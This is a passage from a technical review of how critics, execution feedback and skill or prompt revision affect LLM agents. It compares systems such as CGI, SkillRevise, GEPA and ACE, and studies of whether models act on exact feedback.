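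Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence that the explanation matters as well as the corrected action. They trained one version of each model to produce only the critique of a wrong action, and another to produce only the corrected action. The critique version did better in all eight combinations of model and environment, by 5.0 points on average. One combination accounts for much of this gap, and without it the average is 3.1 points. An explanation of a mistake often implies the corrected action, so the comparison doesn't fully separate their effects.

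### Why the fine-tuned actor gained less

The trained critic raised the fine-tuned actor's average by only 10.55 points. On WebShop, where this actor already scored 76.12, the trained critic lowered its score slightly and GPT-4o lowered it by 20 points. The high starting score may explain these losses.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. On ScienceWorld, the fine-tuned actor scored 18 points higher than the original actor before either used the trained critic, but 13 points lower once both did. Fine-tuning on expert runs apparently made the model worse at using critiques, perhaps because those runs contain no critiques, so training on them rewards the model for continuing with its own plan.

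CGI's critique-action pairs are meant to correct this. After one round of training, the actor averaged 68.50 with the critic's help. When Yang and colleagues left out the pairs, it averaged 50.37, lower than the original model's 61.44 with the same critic. The drop was largest on ScienceWorld (26.9 points) and smallest on WebShop (5.4). Leaving out the pairs also removed several thousand training examples, so part of the drop could come from having less data. But the actor did worse than the untrained model, which suggests that it needed practice at following critiques.

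After three rounds, the actor averaged 74.20 with the critic, compared with 58.21 after three rounds of fine-tuning on successful runs with no critic at any stage. This advantage again comes from ScienceWorld and TextCraft, since the version without a critic did slightly better on WebShop (78.21 against 76.17).

### Critiquing only some of the actions

At every step, CGI generates five candidate actions, five critiques and a final action, which makes eleven outputs where an ordinary agent generates one. Calling the critic less often saves computation and can improve results. Park, Im and Kwon (2026) tested this in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, using ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both actor and critic. The critic had no access to correct actions, and whenever it was called, the agent carried out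 its suggestion.

Their system calls the critic only when the actor is unsure. It calculates a probability q(a) for each of the n allowed actions from the actor's own token probabilities, and then two measures of uncertainty:

H = −Σ q(a) log q(a) / log n

m = log q(best action) − log q(second-best action)

H is close to 0 when the actor strongly favours one action and equals 1 when all actions are equally likely. A small m means the top two actions are nearly tied. The system adds 1 to H if m is below a set limit, and calls the critic if the total exceeds a threshold.

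Suppose the actor assigns a probability of 50% to going to the bathroom, 40% to picking up the thermometer and 10% to looking around. H is then about 0.86. This is well above the thresholds of 0.30 to 0.45 that Park and colleagues found to work about equally well, so the system calls the critic. If the probabilities are instead 96%, 2% and 2%, H is about 0.18 and the top two probabilities are far apart, so the agent acts without a critique.

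| When the system calls the critic | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.0% | 50,000 |
| At every step | 62.0% | 282,000 |
| When the actor is unsure | 78.3% | 56,000 |

All three versions also fine-tuned the actor on its own successes during the test. An imperfect critic that comments on every step has more chances to replace a right action with a wrong one, which probably explains part of the 16-point gap. The selective system scored only 4 points higher than an existing method that criticises every step and was given the same fine-tuning (78.3% against 74.2%), but it used a sixth of the tokens. It can't catch mistakes the actor is confident about. If the actor gave 96% to going to the bathroom, the critic wouldn't be called and so couldn't point out the thermometer.

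Predicting failure accurately isn't enough to make an intervention useful. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict from an agent's steps whether its run would fail. The critic rated a step from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the last action or added a warning.

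On HotpotQA questions, these interventions lowered the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Qwen3-8B's fell by 2 to 7 points. When the interventions came at random steps, about as often as the critic's, Qwen3-8B had a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% with the critic in the same test. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from the interruption itself.

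More detailed feedback didn't reliably help. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation that the agent's own model wrote about the task and the suspect action. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached with no intervention. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Vasudev and colleagues apply the same break-even calculation to whole runs to determine when intervention helps. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, intervention made 12% of failing runs succeed and 56% of successful runs fail. It should therefore help an agent whose success rate is below 0.12/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 18%. The agent's success rate in the pilot was 11%, and on the full set of 202 tasks the best version of the intervention raised it from 5.8% to 8.6%. They recommend running a pilot like this before deploying a critic.

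Nearly all the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, often because the agent abandoned a right answer it already had. In CGI, by contrast, critiques changed the actor's choices most often in the first fifth of a run, and Yang and colleagues credit them with reducing fruitless exploration. The difference probably comes from how well the agents start. An untrained Llama-3-8B usually starts badly, so a correction can do little harm, while an agent that often has the answer after one step does better if the critic waits.

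## Feedback from execution records, used to revise skills and prompts

An agent's run leaves a record that includes its tool calls, the errors they returned and the results of any tests. A model can use this record to rewrite a prompt or skill that the agent will read on later runs, whereas a critique of one action applies only to that action. A skill is a written procedure that the agent loads for a certain kind of task.

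In CRITIC, an earlier system from 2023, a language model checked its answers with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, wrote a critique based on the results, and revised the answer. Chen and colleagues report that almost every new refinement system in their survey also bases its critique on an outside signal, such as the result of running code. CRITIC corrected only the current answer, whereas the systems below use similar evidence to revise lasting instructions.

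### How SkillRevise edits a skill

*SKILLREVISE* (2026) describes a system that starts from a skill a model has written before any run. The skill states its purpose, when to use it, a procedure and some constraints. The agent attempts a task with this skill, and a verifier tests the result. If the attempt fails, the system goes through five steps:

1. **Diagnosis.** The system records what the verifier requires (such as file paths, formats and thresholds), which checks failed and probably why, and which checks already pass and must keep passing. If the evidence doesn't point to a fault in the skill, revision stops.
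2. **Retrieval.** The system looks up repair principles in a memory of seven, which the researchers wrote from failures they saw during development. One principle is for output files with missing or wrongly typed fields. It recommends making the agent reload the file and check its fields, and warns against storing the expected values in the skill.
3. **Edit.** A model rewrites the skill using at most three principles. The edit needs an "execution anchor", which consists of an action the agent must perform, the evidence it should inspect, and the place in the procedure where the instruction belongs. "Be careful with the output" would not qualify, but "after writing the JSON file, reload it and check every required key" would.
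4. **New run.** The agent attempts the same task with the edited skill.
5. **Selection.** The system keeps the best version so far, which may be the original. The next round edits the latest version even if it did worse, but the system returns the best one.

The process ends when a run passes or after three revisions.

In one task, the agent has to speed up an online shop. With the initial skill, the checkout takes 916 milliseconds, over the limit of 800, though the tests of the shop's other functions pass. The diagnosis is that the skill is too specific and presents its first plan with too much certainty, with no fallback if that plan isn't enough. The revised skill instructs the agent to measure where the time goes, make the smallest fix, rerun the failing speed test before the wider tests, and keep the page markers that the tests rely on. The next run passes.

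The critic uses the passing tests to identify what to leave unchanged. In another task, the agent had to update a table inside a presentation, and the initial skill led it to corrupt an unrelated exchange rate. The revised skill solved this by having the agent copy all the cells before editing and compare them afterwards.

### How much of the gain comes from structure

The main test of SkillRevise uses 86 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that covers fields such as office work, robotics and finance. GPT-5.5 solved 31 of them (36.05%) without a skill, 34 (39.53%) with a skill written in one go by a standard tool, and 53 (61.63%) after up to three revisions. SkillRevise's own initial skill solved 35 (40.7%), so revision added 18, 12 of them in the first round. The four other models improved too, with Claude Opus 4.7 going from 16 tasks without a skill to 44. Results were much weaker on 70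 hard software tasks, where GPT-5.5 rose from 28 to 33 and Opus 4.7 fell from 32 to 31.

These percentages differ from ordinary test scores because SkillRevise edits a skill for one task using feedback from that task's verifier, and the same verifier then decides whether the task is solved. Each revision also gives the agent another try, which can raise the pass rate even if the skill doesn't improve. If an unchanged skill passes with probability p on each run, the probability of at least one pass in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2 and four runs, that is 59%.

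The researchers therefore compared the full system with versions that lacked some or all of its structure, allowing each up to three revisions.

| Version | Tasks solved (of 86) |
|---|---|
| Initial skill, no revision | 35 |
| Full system | 53 |
| Without the diagnosis | 28 |
| Without the list of what to preserve | 42 |
| Without execution anchors | 44 |
| Without repair principles | 45 |
| Free-form revision | 52 |
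| Three rounds of plain rewriting | 33 |

Free-form revision is the most direct test of the structured edit. It keeps the same loop of runs and selection, but the model rewrites the skill freely from the feedback, without principles or fault categories. This version solved only one task fewer than the full system, so the structured edit added almost nothing to the success rate. Free-form revision wasn't wholly unstructured, though, because the model was still instructed not to break checks that already passed. *SKILLREVISE* credits the structured edit mainly with making revisions easier to trace and inspect.

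Plain rewriting did much worse. The model received feedback from the verifier, rewrote the skill and tried again three times, and ended up solving two fewer tasks than with the initial skill. *SKILLREVISE* concludes that extra rewriting and retries alone don't explain the system's gain. However, the researchers scored plain rewriting on its third version, regardless of earlier results, while the full system keeps any version that passes. Under that rule, plain rewriting would have kept the initial skill's 35 successes and added any from later versions. The 20-task gap therefore reflects both structure and keeping the best version, and the free-form result suggests that the edit's structure contributes less.

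The other rows are hard to reconcile with this. The system solved 8 to 11 fewer tasks when the list of what to preserve, the anchors or the principles were removed individually, but only one fewer when the whole structured edit was replaced. Without the diagnosis, it solved fewer tasks than with the initial skill, which shouldn't happen if it keeps the best version seen. Large differences between runs could be responsible, or the remaining prompts may work badly when a part they rely on is missing. Either way, these rows are weak evidence for the value of each part.

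### Revision compared with trying again

The most important comparison is with an unrevised skill given the same number of tries. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, reran SkillRevise on all 87 SkillsBench tasks alongside their own system, SkillPlumber. Each system had an initial run and up to five revisions. The retry column, calculated from figures in their appendix, gives the number of tasks the unchanged initial skill solved in up to six runs.

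| Tasks solved (of 87) | Initial skill, one run | Initial skill, up to six runs | SkillRevise | SkillPlumber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35 | 51 | 52 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34 | 45 | 48 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 46 | 44 | 54 |

Across the three models, SkillRevise solved 144 tasks and simple retrying solved 142. Tan and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and their setup differed from the original. But unless something went wrong in the rerun, most of SkillRevise's gain on this benchmark could come from having more tries.

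The revised skills may still be useful. An unchanged skill that passes once in six runs will probably fail next time, while a revised one may pass reliably. There is also some indirect evidence that the revised skills contain useful instructions. SkillRevise tested skills revised by GPT-5.5 with other models on 57 tasks. Opus 4.7 solved 33 tasks with the skills and 16 without them, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 27 and 14. Two other models gained only 3 and 5 tasks. But GPT-5.5 had already solved these tasks with the skills, and the test didn't compare the revised skills with unrevised ones.

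*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same research group, edited each skill using one set of tasks, chose the best version on a second set and measured the final score on a separate third set. It tried this with three models on five benchmarks, which gave 14 usable combinations. In 11 of them, an edited skill did best on the second set, and in nine of those 11 it also improved the final score.

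The chosen skills raised the final score by 29 to 38 points on spreadsheet tasks, but changed it by only −0.4 to +2.3 points on search questions. For GPT-5.5, Liu and colleagues also compared the edited skill with repeated tries using the original skill, counting a task as solved if any try succeeded. The retries came within half a point of the edited skill on search questions but remained 31 points behind on spreadsheets, so retrying can't explain the spreadsheet gain. This is possibly because spreadsheet tasks have conventions that an agent rarely finds by chance but can follow once they are in the skill.

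Records of failure were also more useful than records of success. All 11 chosen skills came from runs where the critic had seen failures, alone or with successes. On the spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.5's score rose from 50.2% to 85.8% when it learned only from failures, and fell to 47.7% when it learned only from successes.

### Was the instruction wrong, or did the agent ignore it?

A failed test doesn't show which instruction to change. The skill may have given the agent a wrong instruction, or the agent may have ignored a correct one. A reviser that confuses the two may rewrite a correct instruction or repeat one that the agent will ignore again.

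Before SkillPlumber proposes an edit, a judge model reads the execution record and labels each instruction as followed, not followed, or not covered, meaning the situation it addresses never came up. The judge's input doesn't include whether the run passed, so it can't infer from a failure that an instruction was at fault.

In one example, a skill tells the agent to report a settlement total in US dollars. The agent sees that all the orders are in euros, decides that no conversion is needed and reports the total in euros. The instruction is labeled "not followed", and the record shows the agent's reason. The instruction was right, so the revision only has to add that conversion is required even when every order uses the same currency.

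The model that writes the revision also predicts what the edit will change, compares the prediction with the next run, and can withdraw an edit that didn't work. With each model, SkillPlumber solved 8 or 9 more tasks than retrying did, so its advantage doesn't come only from extra tries. With GPT-5.5, it recovered 24 tasks that had failed with the initial skill. Without the labels, it recovered 5 fewer, which modestly supports specifying what the diagnosis must contain.

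The first diagnosis can also limit every later revision. *SkillHEX* (2026) reports that SkillRevise soon stops improving because it builds on its first explanation of the failure. SkillHEX keeps several possible explanations, turns them into tests and can return to an earlier explanation. It beat the strongest competing method by up to 9.5 percentage points on the 87 SkillsBench tasks, though this comparison too was made by the developers of a rival system.

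### Causal error graphs

In a long run, one mistake often leads to others, and the last may be the most visible. Suppose a customer service agent opens the wrong booking, applies that booking's refund rules and pays a refund that the customer isn't due. A reviser that looks only at the end of the record might add an instruction about refunds, when the agent needs to check that it has the right booking.

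Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anomalies to Failures*, separate these cases with a causal error graph. They distinguish three things:

- An anomaly is something irregular that didn't cause the bad result, such as the repeated search.
- An error is a mistake that contributed to the bad result. Opening the wrong booking is a root error, and applying the wrong rules is a propagated error because it follows from the first.
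- A failure is the bad result itself, here the wrong refund.

The graph attaches each error to the step where it happened. Arrows show which errors caused or amplified others and which contributed to the failure. An irregularity counts as an error only if a path of arrows leads from it to a failure. The system also estimates each error's repair value, the likelihood that fixing that error alone would prevent the failure.

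Building these graphs accurately is still difficult. Yang and colleagues tested their system on 100 failed runs from web research, tool use in conversations, and software repair. AI agents produced the reference graphs, criticising and revising them until two agents had no more objections. Graphs by human experts matched these references with a score of 71.5 out of 100. The best version of the system scored 51.6 with loose matching, two points more than the same model working as an ordinary coding agent with the steps already marked. With exact matching it scored 20.5, and 2.0 for the arrows from one error to another. Exact matching is strict, since both errors must have the right step and category, but these arrows are needed to tell a root error from its consequences.

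Yang and colleagues also tested whether the graphs help an agent when it retries a task. The agent received either a general note to retry or a hint from the reference graph. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Hint for the second attempt | Conversations (36) | Web research (29) | Software repair (35) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General note to retry | 28 | 2 | 5 | 35 |
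| The failure | 33 | 3 | 6 | 42 |
| The causal errors | 29 | 5 | 6 | 40 |
| Only errors worth repairing first | 30 | 5 | 3 | 38 |

Most of the improvement came from retrying with no diagnosis, which recovered 35 of the 100 failed runs. Describing the failure added seven, while describing the errors behind it added five. In web research, where the agent has to revisit its evidence, describing the errors helped more than describing the failure, but only by two tasks. Yang and colleagues rightly treat these results as preliminary. They also used the reference graphs, so hints from the system's own, less accurate graphs might help less. Distinguishing root errors from their consequences makes sense when editing a skill, but this test doesn't yet show that it leads to better repairs.

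### How GEPA turns evaluation text into prompts

An evaluator often produces useful text before it gives a score. For instance, a compiler prints an error message explaining why a program failed, but the scoring code may reduce this to a zero. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a prompt optimiser that keeps the text.

GEPA runs the current prompt on a few training examples. A model then reads the prompt, the run records, the scores and the evaluator's text. It works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a larger validation set. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on that set.

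GEPA keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation question, unless another prompt makes it redundant. It then picks one to revise, with probability proportional to the number of questions on which that prompt has the top score. Suppose that out of ten questions, prompt A solves 1 to 8 and prompt B solves only 8, 9 and 10. Always revising the best prompt would ignore B, even though B solves two questions that A doesn't. GEPA instead picks A with probability 8/11 and B with probability 3/11.

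One system searches for documents twice to answer a question. Its original prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to write a query. GEPA's version specifies that the query should look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the second query should name the region.

Over six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 45.2 to 54.9 and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. With Qwen3-8B, it beat a reinforcement learning method on five of the six, using about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per benchmark compared with 24,000. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the text feedback, because the two methods also search differently. Agrawal and colleagues ran a separate test on four benchmarks, varying only the choice of which prompt to revise. GEPA gained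 12.4 points and always revising the best prompt gained 6.1, so about half of GEPA's gain depended on how it chose among its prompts.

GEPA normally picks its feedback examples at random. *AdaGEPA* (2026) replaces at most one of them with an example that targets a weakness of the current prompt, and reports higher average validation scores across six benchmarks.

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA with two newer models and found that its benefit varies. On 250 maths problems, Qwen3.8-27B improved from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8%. They attribute DeepSeek's gain mainly to more complete and readable final answers, not to better reasoning. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, where Agrawal and colleagues had reported gains of 20 to 31 points. However, the original system had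 to search for its documents, while the newer one received ten paragraphs with each question, so a better search query could no longer help.

GEPA sometimes fails to find a better prompt. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a search with about 8,000 evaluations in which no proposed prompt beat the original. The score recorded only whether the model's response matched a human's in endorsing or not endorsing the user's action. Such a score may give the critic little to explain, though a good prompt may also be hard to find for this task.

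### When the best version is only lucky

Both GEPA and SkillRevise return the best version they have seen. This protects against bad edits, but it also favours versions that happened to do well on the examples used for selection. Giummarra and colleagues estimate how large this effect can be. If k candidates are no better than the original, the best of them will still appear better by about

(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

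where n is the number of examples and σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between a candidate's score and the original's. The formula treats the candidates as independent, so it's only a rough guide.

SkillOpt is an optimiser that accepts an edit to a skill only if it raises the score on a selection set. On maths with DeepSeek, SkillOpt tried 20 edits on 50 problems, and σ was 0.24. With these values, the formula gives an apparent gain of 8.3 points from luck alone. The selected skill gained 6.0 points on the selection set but only 0.4 on new problems. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the selected skill raised the selection score from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered the score on new questions by about 3 points.

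Choosing between more candidates takes more examples. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, only 55 of 388 candidate skills set a new best score on the selection set. One of the chosen skills raised GPT-5.5's selection score on maths by 5.7 points but lowered its final score by 6.6. SkillRevise is an extreme case because it may select a skill after a single pass on a single task. It is safer to run such a skill several times before reusing it, preferably on new tasks of a similar kind.

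The candidates also need to include the original skill and the option of using no skill. SkillRevise doesn't include the no-skill option. In one task, removing filler words from a video, the agent succeeded without a skill but failed with the initial skill and all the revisions, so the system returned a skill that made the agent worse.

### ACE and the danger of rewriting everything

Selection can reject a bad rewrite, but an agent that updates its notes as it works may have no validation set to check them against. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a case of what they call context collapse. As an agent worked through AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, a model rewrote all its notes after each task. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%,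 below the 63.7% the agent had reached with no notes.

ACE updates its list of lessons item by item instead of rewriting the whole list. One model attempts the tasks, a second draws lessons from the record of those attempts, and a third turns the lessons into short separate items. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. Ordinary code then adds the new items to the list, leaving the old ones as they are, and periodically merges near-duplicates. A poor update can still add bad advice, but it can't erase the rest of the list.

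With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%. On two financial tasks, ACE raised the average from 69.1% to 81.9%, and GEPA to 72.5%. On the easier AppWorld tasks, the average score was 53.3% with no notes, 56.9% with ACE but without its itemised updates, and 70.3% with the full system, so about four fifths of the gain depended on how the system stored the lessons. This is some of the best evidence that structure helps, though it concerns how a system saves feedback, not how a critic words it.

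A lesson's level of detail matters, as well as whether it survives revision. Zhang and colleagues criticise GEPA for favouring short, general prompts that leave out useful detail. However, the GEPA prompt they print for AppWorld is too specific in places. Its advice on organising files includes moving those created in March to a folder called Rome, which was presumably right for one training task but is useless for most others. To prevent such edits, SkillRevise instructs its reviser to replace details of one task with a rule for similar tasks.

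Brief critiques did better in the translation experiments, but each critique applied to only one draft. A set of notes has to cover many future tasks, so it may need to be longer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks, such as HotpotQA, need only short instructions. ACE's notes also more than doubled the model's input per AppWorld task, although reusing stored computation can avoid much of the extra processing.

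ACE works best when the record reliably shows what succeeded. On AppWorld it scored 57.2% even without the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code ran. A task of labelling terms in financial reports had no such signal, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE updated its notes during the test without the correct answers.

Occasional bad lessons did less damage. Zhang and colleagues replaced lessons for the labelling task with deliberately harmful ones. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful lessons, 76.1% when every fifth update was harmful, and 66.7% when every update was. ACE apparently tolerates a fair number of mistakes as long as most of its feedback is sound.

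## Whether the actor carries out the feedback

When a revision fails, the feedback may have been wrong or incomplete, or the actor may have failed to act on good feedback. A better critic fixes only the first problem. To measure separately how well the actor carries out feedback, experimenters need feedback they know is correct and complete.

An actor may seem to ignore feedback when it lacks the information to act on it. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested two small models on 50 text-based games, with at most four model calls per game. A program checked the model's proposals and sent feedback when it rejected one. When the feedback gave the location of the fault, the value found there and the alternatives the program would accept, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B completed 22 more games than with raw error messages, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 21 more.

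Most of the gain came from the list of alternatives. When the feedback gave only the location and the value, the models succeeded about as often as with raw messages. They didn't have enough information to use that feedback, though the result alone could have suggested that they were ignoring it. The layout again made little difference, since prose did nearly as well as JSON.

### Revising with complete and correct feedback

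Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, used only requirements that a program can check completely. They tested 19 models on 480 cases in each of three families:

- Exact-length tasks set a word count and three to five words or phrases that the text must contain.
- Lexical tasks require certain words to appear, to stand at certain positions or to end certain sentences.
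- Compositional tasks set the number of sentences, and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

Each model wrote a first draft and could revise it up to eight times. After every failed draft, the verifier listed all the remaining violations. The verifier's rules also determined whether a draft passed, so t is 1 and f is 0 in the accuracy formula, and differences in repair come from the actor. The table shows eight of the models.

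| Final success (%) | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
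| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The two strongest models, both from 2026, met nearly every requirement. Size alone doesn't explain the differences among the rest, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, beat Qwen3 32B by 20 points. A pass means only that the text follows the checkable rules. The experiment doesn't measure writing quality, so a model could reach the word count with padding.

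Even the best models needed several rounds on the exact-length tasks:

| Exact-length success (%) | First draft | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 71.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 14.0 | 15.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 29% of its failed drafts on the first revision. An agent that allows only one revision would therefore get much less from this model than its final score suggests.

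The main experiment has no control in which the models retry without feedback, but luck can't explain the best exact-length results. If GPT-5.6 Sol had written nine independent drafts, each with an average 5.2% chance of passing, at least one would have passed in no more than 38% of cases. This argument doesn't apply to the compositional tasks, where 96.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts passed.

### Requested and actual changes in length

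The exact-length tasks allow a direct comparison between what the feedback asked for and what the actor did. Let d(t) be the number of words in draft t minus the target, and let a(t) be the change in word count that the actor makes next. Then

d(t+1) = d(t) + a(t)

and the correction is exact if a(t) = −d(t). Suppose the target is 100 words and the draft has 112, so d = 12 and the verifier asks the actor to delete 12 words. If the actor deletes 7, d falls to 5. If it then deletes 9, d becomes −4 and the text is too short, so it has to add 4 words to finish. An actor that deleted 30 words from the first draft would have edited in the right direction but increased the error from 12 words to 18.

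Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same drafts and varied only the number of words they asked the models to add or delete, from 1 to 50. On 48 texts, Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so 47% of the time and left the word count unchanged another 50% of the time. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero for every tested request between deleting 10 words and adding 20. These results don't show whether the models ignored the request or couldn't carry it out, since they may have tried and miscounted.

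Training made a large difference for one of these models. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B edited in the right direction only 31% of the time, and Qwen3 8B did so 39% of the time.

A model that writes better first drafts has less to fix, which could explain some of the gaps in final success. In a test of this, models revised each other's drafts on 240 exact-length cases.

| Author of the first draft | Success when Llama 3.1 8B revises (%) | Success when the author revises (%) |
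|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4 | 8.3 |

Llama succeeded more often when revising these drafts than when revising its own (76.2%). The other three models succeeded in only 13% to 34% of cases when they revised Llama's drafts. The gap therefore comes from how the models revise, not from better first drafts.

Uptake also depends on the format of the prompt. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.0% of the exact-length cases when the prompts used its own chat format and 47.7% when they used a common plain-text format. In a test on 60 cases, a "structured" version of the feedback prompt did worse than the standard version with all three models tested. Llama, for instance, solved 39 cases with it and 50 with the standard prompt. The test was small, but designers have reason to measure uptake again whenever they change the layout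 of their feedback.

### Repeated drafts and the dialogue history

When an actor keeps failing, it often returns to a draft that the verifier has already rejected. Depending on the task family, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft, and 49% to 71% ended with three identical drafts in a row. The locally run models always output their most probable next token, which makes exact repeats more likely, but random sampling left success rates roughly the same in the 60-case test.

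Repeated drafts are a useful warning sign that a run may fail. Among exact-length runs still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repeated drafts had much lower odds of succeeding later, even after adjusting for the size of the remaining error. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues continued 144 selected failures for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama.

One possible reason the actor repeats drafts is that the prompt still contains the earlier ones, which it may copy. To test this, the researchers took exact-length runs in which the actor had just repeated a draft and continued each run twice, once with the earlier dialogue and once without it. Both continuations included the same current draft and verifier's report.

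Removing the history increased how often Llama 3.1 8B produced a new draft at the next step by 42 percentage points, and GLM-4 9B by 49 points. Final success rose much less, from 9 to 18 of 83 runs for Llama and from 4 to 10 of 120 for GLM. The history apparently contributes a lot to repetition, but most runs still failed without it.

On other tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition worse. Across nine combinations of model and task, the share of runs that produced a new draft changed by between −61 and +36 points. One reason is that an actor sometimes repeats its first draft immediately. Deleting the history then recreates the prompt that produced the repeat, and in 199 of 209 such runs the actor wrote the same text again. Excluding these runs changed the effect for Qwen3 14B on a sentence-length task from −32 points to +13. An agent that detects this kind of repeat needs to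 change something else, such as how it samples its next draft.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that shortening the history by replacing previous attempts with a summary can also lower the success rate.

### Feedback Friction

Hitting an exact word count is an unusual skill, and a model that is bad at it may still make good use of an explanation. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, measured uptake on questions with known answers, including competition maths, science and trivia. They tested five models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. After each wrong answer, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. There were three kinds of feedback:

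- a bare statement that the answer was wrong
- an explanation from the same model, which could see the right answer and, where available, a worked solution
- an explanation from GPT-4.1 mini, with access to the same information

A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 (73.3%) with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 14 when it was told only whether its answers were correct.

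The researchers compared these results with a target, the accuracy they estimated a model would reach if it used all the feedback successfully. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME, or about five to seven problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they were 3 to 8 points below it.

Another model, o4-mini, then classified the remaining errors of the two versions of Claude. Depending on the task and version, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning the actor failed to use clear and accurate feedback. It attributed up to 31% to faulty feedback. In a sample, human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels.

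"Resistance" covers both an actor that keeps its answer despite the feedback and one that can't carry out the advice, and both probably occurred. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong. GPQA questions have four options, so an actor that never repeated a rejected answer would reach 100% by its fourth attempt, but Maverick reached about 86% after ten rounds of being told only whether its answer was right. No model exceeded 20% on multiplying five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, which looks more like a lack of skill, though the feedback was also weaker on that task.

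Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations for the resistance. They found that it had no consistent link to how familiar a topic was, estimated from Wikipedia page views, and hardly any link to the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so a few unusually hard questions can't explain the pattern.

The June 2025 abstract of *Feedback Friction* lists overconfidence among the causes the researchers ruled out, but the published version reports that confident answers resist correction. To measure confidence, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the entropy, which is 0 when all 50 agree and higher when they are spread over several answers. The share of errors that feedback repaired rose from nearly zero at the lowest entropy to between 0.4 and 0.8 at higher levels.

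This explanation is weaker than it sounds, because the model gave the 50 answers after reading the feedback. If it gave the same wrong answer every time, it had already failed to use the feedback, so the measure partly restates the problem. The measure could still help an agent recognise when another round of feedback is unlikely to work. Asking the actor directly doesn't help with this, because the models said more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback and would update their beliefs, including when they then repeated the error.

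Sampling more randomly in later rounds barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried helped more, though accuracy still fell short of the target. On multiple-choice questions, this method removes wrong options mechanically, so the improvement doesn't show that the model made better use of the explanation.

### Correcting broken rules during a task

Agents can also get exact feedback while they work. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks with rules for using tools. The rules included limits on the number of tool calls, their order and the format of the final answer. Tasks had seven kinds of rule on average. When a model broke a rule, a program returned a detailed report and a request for a correction.

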